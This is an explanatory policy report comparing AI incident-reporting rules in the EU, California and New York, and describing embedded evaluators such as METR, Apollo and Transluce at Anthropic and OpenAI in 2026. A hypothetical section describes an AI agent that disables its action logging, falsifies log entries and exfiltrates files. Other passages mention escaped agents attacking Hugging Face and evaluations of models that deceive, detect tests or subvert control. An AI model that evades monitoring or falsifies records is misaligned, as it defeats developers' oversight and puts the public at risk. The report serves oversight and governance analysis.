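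The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. The code sets a two-day deadline for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. It counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured.

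A company that has signed the code must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should describe the chain of events and its root cause, so the AI Office can expect far more technical detail than Cal OES. It is less clear how these duties apply to a model that a company uses only internally and has not released in Europe.

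European officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, and they do not have to publish regular summaries of them. Arnold and Llerena note that the Commission and member states can share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. An American agency might then learn more about an accident in California from European officials than from California's state government.

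The table compares these rules with those for select agents.

| | Select agents (US) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Registered laboratories | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | Theft, loss, release or worker exposure, even without illness | Mostly actual harm, plus some deception by models | Almost the same as California | Serious harm and, under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
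| Who sees it | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, and police for thefts and losses | Cal OES, and other officials if it or the attorney general shares the report | A state AI office, and other government bodies it chooses | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public gets | Annual totals | Anonymised annual report from January 2027 | Anonymised annual report from January 2028 | No regular summary required |
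| Can other operators learn from it? | Somewhat, through a forum and workshops for laboratories | Only from the annual report or voluntary warnings | Similar, though the office may add safety information | Only if the AI Office or the company passes on the lessons |

The select agent programme requires laboratories to report a missing vial even if nobody falls ill. It therefore collects reports of many incidents that could serve as warnings, and its main weakness is that it does not pass them on well. California's SB 53 does not require developers to report most such incidents. For example, they have to report stolen model weights only if somebody is hurt as a result.

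### A stolen model and a runaway agent

A hypothetical case shows how little other developers might learn under SB 53. In March 2027, an intruder exploits an unknown flaw in common server software and copies the weights of a California company's best model. The company does not have to tell Cal OES because nobody is injured. The $1 billion threshold does not apply, however valuable the weights are, because it covers harm caused by a model's conduct, and here a person stole the weights.

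A rival that uses the same server software gets no warning from the state and remains open to the same attack. The public learns of the theft only if the company chooses to disclose it or another law requires disclosure, such as securities rules on serious cyberattacks at listed companies. Under the EU code, a company that had signed would have to send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the theft, but the AI Office would not have to warn the rival either.

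In September the thieves use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. Once the company discovers the connection, it has 15 days to report the incident to Cal OES, or 24 hours to alert the police or another authority if more deaths seem imminent. Its short statement does not have to name the flaw in the server software, and Cal OES has no duty to tell the rival even if it does. In January 2028, ten months after the intruder got in, the annual report might record that a theft of weights led to a death.

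In the other case, an AI agent is doing routine programming inside a company. It turns off the software that records its actions, writes false entries in the log, and copies files to an outside server for two days before an engineer notices. Nobody is hurt, so the clause on loss of control does not apply. The clause on deception might, because the agent misled its developer outside a test. The company must decide whether the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

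If the company reports the episode, Cal OES will receive a brief statement and may later add one incident to its totals. A rival with similar agents would want to know how the agent turned off the recording software, but could not learn that from a total. If the company decides not to report the episode, it might still appear in the company's next summary of internal-use risks. Only a few officials could read that summary, so neither the public nor the rival would learn of the episode from it.

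### Confidential reporting in aviation

There are good reasons to keep parts of these reports secret. A public report on the theft could reveal the server flaw before anyone had repaired it, and an account of how the agent avoided monitoring might help someone get another agent to do the same. Companies may also write more candidly if journalists and competitors cannot read the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose incidents attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

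The best-known evidence that confidentiality can encourage reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no reliable way to pass the warning to TWA's.

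The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust a regulator that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent more than two million reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. That total does not show how much confidentiality alone contributed, because pilots who report promptly can also avoid some penalties for unintentional violations.

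NASA removes details that could identify the people involved and keeps the reports separate from FAA enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. It then alerts organisations that can correct a hazard, publishes a safety newsletter and maintains a database that anyone can search. Pilots can learn from mistakes at other airlines without knowing who made them.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents and publishes reports that name the airline and explain the causes, so confidentiality in aviation mainly helps to collect reports of near misses. SB 53, by contrast, keeps reports of the worst events confidential and does not require developers to report most near misses.

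SB 53 also gives less protection to people who report. Its ban on retaliation covers employees with certain safety jobs, and large developers must let those employees report serious dangers anonymously within the company. But the law offers no leniency to an engineer who admits to causing an incident, and no immunity to the company. A candid report could reveal that the company had broken its own safety framework, for which the attorney general can seek a penalty. Keeping the report from the public does little to reassure a company that mainly fears action by the state. A similar problem arose at Texas A&M, where reporting an infection would have exposed a breach of the access rules.

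Aviation's system would not work unchanged for AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one had a particular incident, whereas thousands of pilots might make the same mistake on an approach. A lesson about avoiding an AI monitor might also help an attacker, which a lesson about a confusing chart is unlikely to do. Cal OES could address both problems by sending technical warnings privately to security and safety staff at other developers, then publishing a less detailed account once they had fixed the fault.

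### Federal law and proposed changes

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that New York adopted its law during this dispute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law to replace the state rules. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described the laws in California, New York and Illinois as enacted.

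Under SB 53, Cal OES may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, even if it does not require a report to California. A single federal office might more easily notice the same fault at several companies. But California could fail to learn of accidents within its borders unless the federal government passed the reports on.

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough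 information about serious incidents.

On 18 November the state published recommendations that included wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The legal definition of a critical safety incident had not changed by early December. SB 53 requires an annual review of which models and companies it should cover, but the review does not cover the definition of an incident, so legislators will have to change that themselves.

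Arnold and Llerena want developers to report thefts of weights and losses of control even when nobody is hurt. To limit the burden during an emergency, a company could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the incident. They would also give officials the power to warn the public and vulnerable companies. In the invented theft, officials could have told the rival in March about the flaw in its server software, six months before the hospital attack.

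## Evaluators inside AI companies and disputes over disclosure, 2026

California's lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, so AI companies still choose which outsiders may look for unreported problems. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and can use some of its internal systems. They can learn far more than someone who only sends a model questions, but their agreements let the company redact their reports.

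### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Before Anthropic let evaluators inside the company, it had a simpler arrangement in which it wrote a report on the risks of its own models, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, read the private version and published an opinion. The first such opinion was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out.

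Anthropic again shared an unredacted report with METR, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its review in March. The public version of the report had five redactions, each with a stated reason. METR checked whether the reasons were accurate and whether the missing passages mattered to its disagreements with Anthropic. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR thought those labels appropriate, although it noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had labelled the fifth redaction as protecting public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention "operational security".

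This kind of check works only when the company marks what it has taken out, because readers otherwise can't tell that anything is missing. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR had seen a good deal of private material by then, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report had no specific redactions for it to assess, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave other evidence out.

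Other companies had also begun to show unreleased models to METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors could therefore let the same evaluator examine their best models for a month and still allow it to publish most of the important information.

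### The pledges of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its rivals followed.

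The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because details of its escaped agents' attack on Hugging Face had emerged.

Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could probably keep it by hiring an auditor to query a model for a week.

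Evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a model that works against its developer could do serious damage in that time. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by questioning the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

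Apollo pointed out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument. But its point about timing is sound, because a test can't prevent an accident that happened before the test was run.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

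On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were researchers who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked METR to audit the incident independently, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

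OpenAI explained the dismissals on security grounds, saying that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work required. A week later it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

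The former employees gave a different account in a four-page letter published on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him in person, but never in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department never did.

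In the letter, the three also denied being the source of the leak behind a 1 September article in *The Information* about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak, and they feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

The public evidence is not enough to decide between these accounts. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details of a personnel case private, and a company cannot let each employee decide alone which secrets to share with outsiders. Reading an executive's email without a current reason, if that is what happened, would be a breach at most companies. But employees who work with evaluators cannot tell from OpenAI's statements what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong, so their safest response is to tell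 evaluators as little as possible. A written rule on what these employees may share would have protected both them and the company's secrets.

OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so one of the fears in the letter did not come true. The other is harder to assess, because the November agreements gave evaluators less than Altman had promised but nobody has shown that the dismissals were the reason.

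### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment and a place to work. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

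According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gave up the power to veto METR's conclusions but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic said it did not publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators were supposed to make up for this by seeing the private evidence and giving the public reasoned conclusions.

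Five days later METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had done under the older terms. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR made some small changes, mostly to wording, and did not change any of its conclusions.

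The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but let METR publish it, which is good evidence that it did not use its veto to protect its reputation in this case. A veto may still affect what reviewers write in the first place, and counting redactions would not reveal that effect.

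### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If models do more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has made them safe. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for such acceleration.

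METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting before Anthropic announced its new programme and finishing two weeks after the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

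METR had unusually deep access. Its list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

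The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into a single measure of a model's ability. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

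Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

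METR added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure what to make of it. This increases the loss to readers, because other experts might have noticed an explanation that METR and Anthropic had both missed. An honest summary might have been nearly as good as the evidence itself if that evidence had been a single clear measurement.

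METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An economist who suspects that a shortage of computing power will soon slow the company down therefore cannot check whether METR considered this properly.

Anthropic's stated reason is plausible. A competitor could use a chart showing which part of training had improved most to decide where to invest. Withholding the chart could also be good for safety, since Amodei had called for slower development and a company that publishes its best methods helps everyone go faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and they withhold evidence that legislators would need to decide whether development should slow down.

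### The factor of two

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed in a way that had little to do with trade secrets. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

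The public statement was not false, since it matched the central estimate. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered to readers judging how close the company was to trouble. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, about 1.5% short of two, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The private wording was public by 10 November, when Brinsa quoted it. A rival could learn little of use from the admission that an estimate might be too low. Leaving it out probably protected neither the model weights nor a research method. The omission might have gone unnoticed if METR had seen only the public version.

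In its companion opinion, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in an article that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already reached "dramatic acceleration".

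On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the change, but the public had a specific outside estimate to compare with the company's statements, even though most of the evidence for that estimate was secret.

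Access also changed what outsiders could see. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic allowed METR to use these scores in the published estimate, so the company could evidently disclose some internal results without revealing how it achieved them.

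### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research has the largest team whose size is known, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will look for signs that models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected models, including unreleased ones and earlier versions saved during training, along with relevant training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

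METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a fault in a smaller run would be outside its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce said this was not comparable to "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing power and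 equipment but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker as an outside check because Goodfire's main customers are the people whose work it examines.

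The following table compares the terms of METR's two autumn reviews at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | What the company may redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 20 October | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto it | Any part | METR reported that there were none |
| METR at Anthropic, 5 November | Internal data, interviews, private risk report | METR could share its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
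| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Two public reports | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | One public report, with no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

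The right to disclose redactions stops a company from making a heavily edited report look complete. Apollo calls it "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. But the right does not let an evaluator reveal what the missing evidence was.

### Talking to OpenAI's staff

Many safety researchers were disappointed with the agreements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

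OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. An engineer who notices a fault might therefore have to tell OpenAI that she wants to talk to an outsider. After the October dismissals, she may decide not to. Workers at US nuclear weapons sites, by contrast, can take a complaint straight to the outside safety board.

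Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team switched off a safety check for a weekend. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a statement, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for evidence in the records it can access. If it finds none, it may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot report the engineer's story as a finding. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing a mistaken rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether facts known only to its employees are published.

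OpenAI told the critics that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

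Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but thought the agreements plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. He found it plausible that they fulfilled the White House accord, as OpenAI said they did. Both judgements are reasonable, because the accord called for much less than Altman had pledged.

### Protection from theft or from embarrassment

The companies often said these restrictions protected sensitive information, an explanation that can cover several motives. The table gives the most likely main purpose of each restriction.

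| Restriction | Main purpose | Reason for this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work and company equipment | Protection against theft | Evaluators can study models without taking copies away |
| OpenAI's approval of each Transluce evaluator | Mostly protection against theft | OpenAI can screen for security and confidentiality, and also for conflicts of interest |
| Anthropic's redactions of 5 November | Commercial secrecy | Its stated concern was helping other developers |
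| Ban on Transluce's results for internal-only models | Probably commercial secrecy | The results could reveal unreleased products |
| List of approved employees | Mixed | It limits exposure to unrelated secrets, and also controls whom evaluators hear from |
| Confirmation of what employees say | Something else | It guards against error and gives OpenAI control over publication |
| Anthropic's veto over the 20 October review | Something else | It covered the whole review, whether or not any part was secret |
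| OpenAI's dismissals | Unclear | OpenAI cited information security but gave no details |

Measures against theft seem to have harmed the evaluators' work the least. An evaluator with a company laptop can still run a thorough test, and screening a few people takes much less time than clearing a whole workforce. Commercial secrecy had a larger effect on what the public could learn, as METR's November report shows.

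The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could do more harm than its short mention in Transluce's terms suggests. Apollo argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. If Transluce found that an internal-only model regularly deceived its users and the released models did not, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report, and other developers with similar models would not hear about it from Transluce.

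The finding would at least reach people outside the team that built the model. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes over access or redactions. This is a sensible way to protect a secret without hiding a danger from everyone who could act on it. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so it is more a check on managers than an outside regulator.

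### What readers must take on trust

Deeper access makes an evaluator's conclusion better informed, but readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator more. Gyges argued in September that METR did not deserve so much trust. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considered METR too small for the task.

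METR can point to some evidence of its independence. It took no payment for the November assessment. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. Its reports have also contradicted Anthropic on important points. Anthropic has said that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The social ties remain, however, and may affect how even an honest evaluator interprets ambiguous evidence.

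According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would help with trust, because a second evaluator could run the same test and check the result. Another team could not check the main evidence in the November assessment this way and would need Anthropic to let them see the same internal records.

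Gyges's strongest objection was that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is weak on this point, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The nuclear weapons inspectors also have a legal right of access, although the Energy Department's recent refusals show that this right is not always honored. An evaluator that the company can shut out has a reason to avoid a serious dispute, particularly over a redaction that most readers would never understand.

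Another way to check a redacted report is to show the full version to a few people outside the company and the evaluator. Mowshowitz backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators and their advisers could then compare METR's conclusions with the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors. They would need technical help to understand the evidence, and each additional reader would make a leak somewhat more likely.
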